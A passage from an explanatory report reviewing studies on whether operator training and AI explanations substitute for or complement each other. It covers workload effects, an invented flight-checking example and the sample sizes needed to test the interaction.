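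### Did any of the pairs turn out to be substitutes?

Most of the pairs cannot count as substitutes, because at least one of the two did not clearly improve decisions on its own.

| Study | Training, or what came closest | Explanation, or what came closest | Workload | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues (logic questions) | Tutorial on own and AI's errors | Highlighted text | Not varied | No clear benefit from either, so no verdict |
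| Mozannar and colleagues (traffic lights) | Lessons on where the model fails | Live tips on when to use the model | Not varied; tips took time | Probably substitutes |
| Mozannar and colleagues (MMLU) | Same | Same | Not varied; tips took time | Neither helped, so no verdict |
| Nourani and colleagues | Weaknesses met first | Video segments, detected activities, confidence | Not varied | Explanations did not reduce errors, so no substitution |
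| Leichtmann and colleagues | How the AI worked | Influential features and similar examples | Not varied | Lesson cannot replace explanations |
| *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* | Live reminder to check | Higher transparency | Not varied; transparency lowered perceived workload | Reminder cannot replace transparency |
| Pharmer and colleagues | Aid's criteria, taught beforehand | Live confidence estimates | Not varied | Separate experiments, so no verdict |
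| Ahn and colleagues | Outcome feedback | General or case-by-case | Not varied | Modest effects on accuracy, so little to replace |
| Berger and colleagues | Outcome feedback | Various | Not analysed | Suggests complements, but not randomised |

Whether training substitutes for explanations may depend on how much their content overlaps. In the one likely case of substitution, the training and the tips had the same content, while the one hint of complementarity involved explanations and a source of information about whether those explanations could be trusted. This is still a hypothesis, because the substitution is only probable and the hint of complementarity comes from a comparison between studies.

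Most of these studies measured overall accuracy, which can hide differences between training and explanations. An explanation that makes operators quicker to agree with the system and a lesson that shows them its errors could each raise accuracy by five points and look interchangeable, but operators who had only the explanation would still miss the errors.

### Both kinds of help on a busy shift

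None of the experiments in the table varied workload. Other experiments have studied workload with training or with explanations, but combining their results can't show what happens when a busy operator has both.

The invented example of the 100 flights shows why the answer may depend on how the work is scheduled. Checking and reading take as long as before, and the manager has 12 seconds per flight, either on average or as a separate deadline for each one.

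| Errors caught, of 20 | Neither | Explanations | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds on average | 10 | 11 | 16 | 17 |
| 12 seconds for each flight | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

When the manager can move time between flights, the best plan with both kinds of help is to check every westbound flight fully and use the remaining time to read explanations for eastbound ones. This plan catches only about one more error than training alone. When each flight has its own deadline, the manager can use the explanations but can't act on the training. An organisation could therefore drop the explanations in the first case and the training in the second with little or no loss in errors caught. Neither case is substitution, though, because the dropped help would have been nearly useless to an untrained manager too.

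A real test would have to measure whether the interaction between training and explanations changes with workload. In the earlier example, where 400 operators each judge one wrong recommendation, the margin of error for the interaction was about 19 percentage points. Measuring how much the interaction differs between quiet and busy work, to within the same margin, would take about 1,600 operators, because there would be twice as many groups and each would have to be twice as large. The experiment would need considerably fewer operators if each one judged many wrong recommendations in both quiet and busy sessions.
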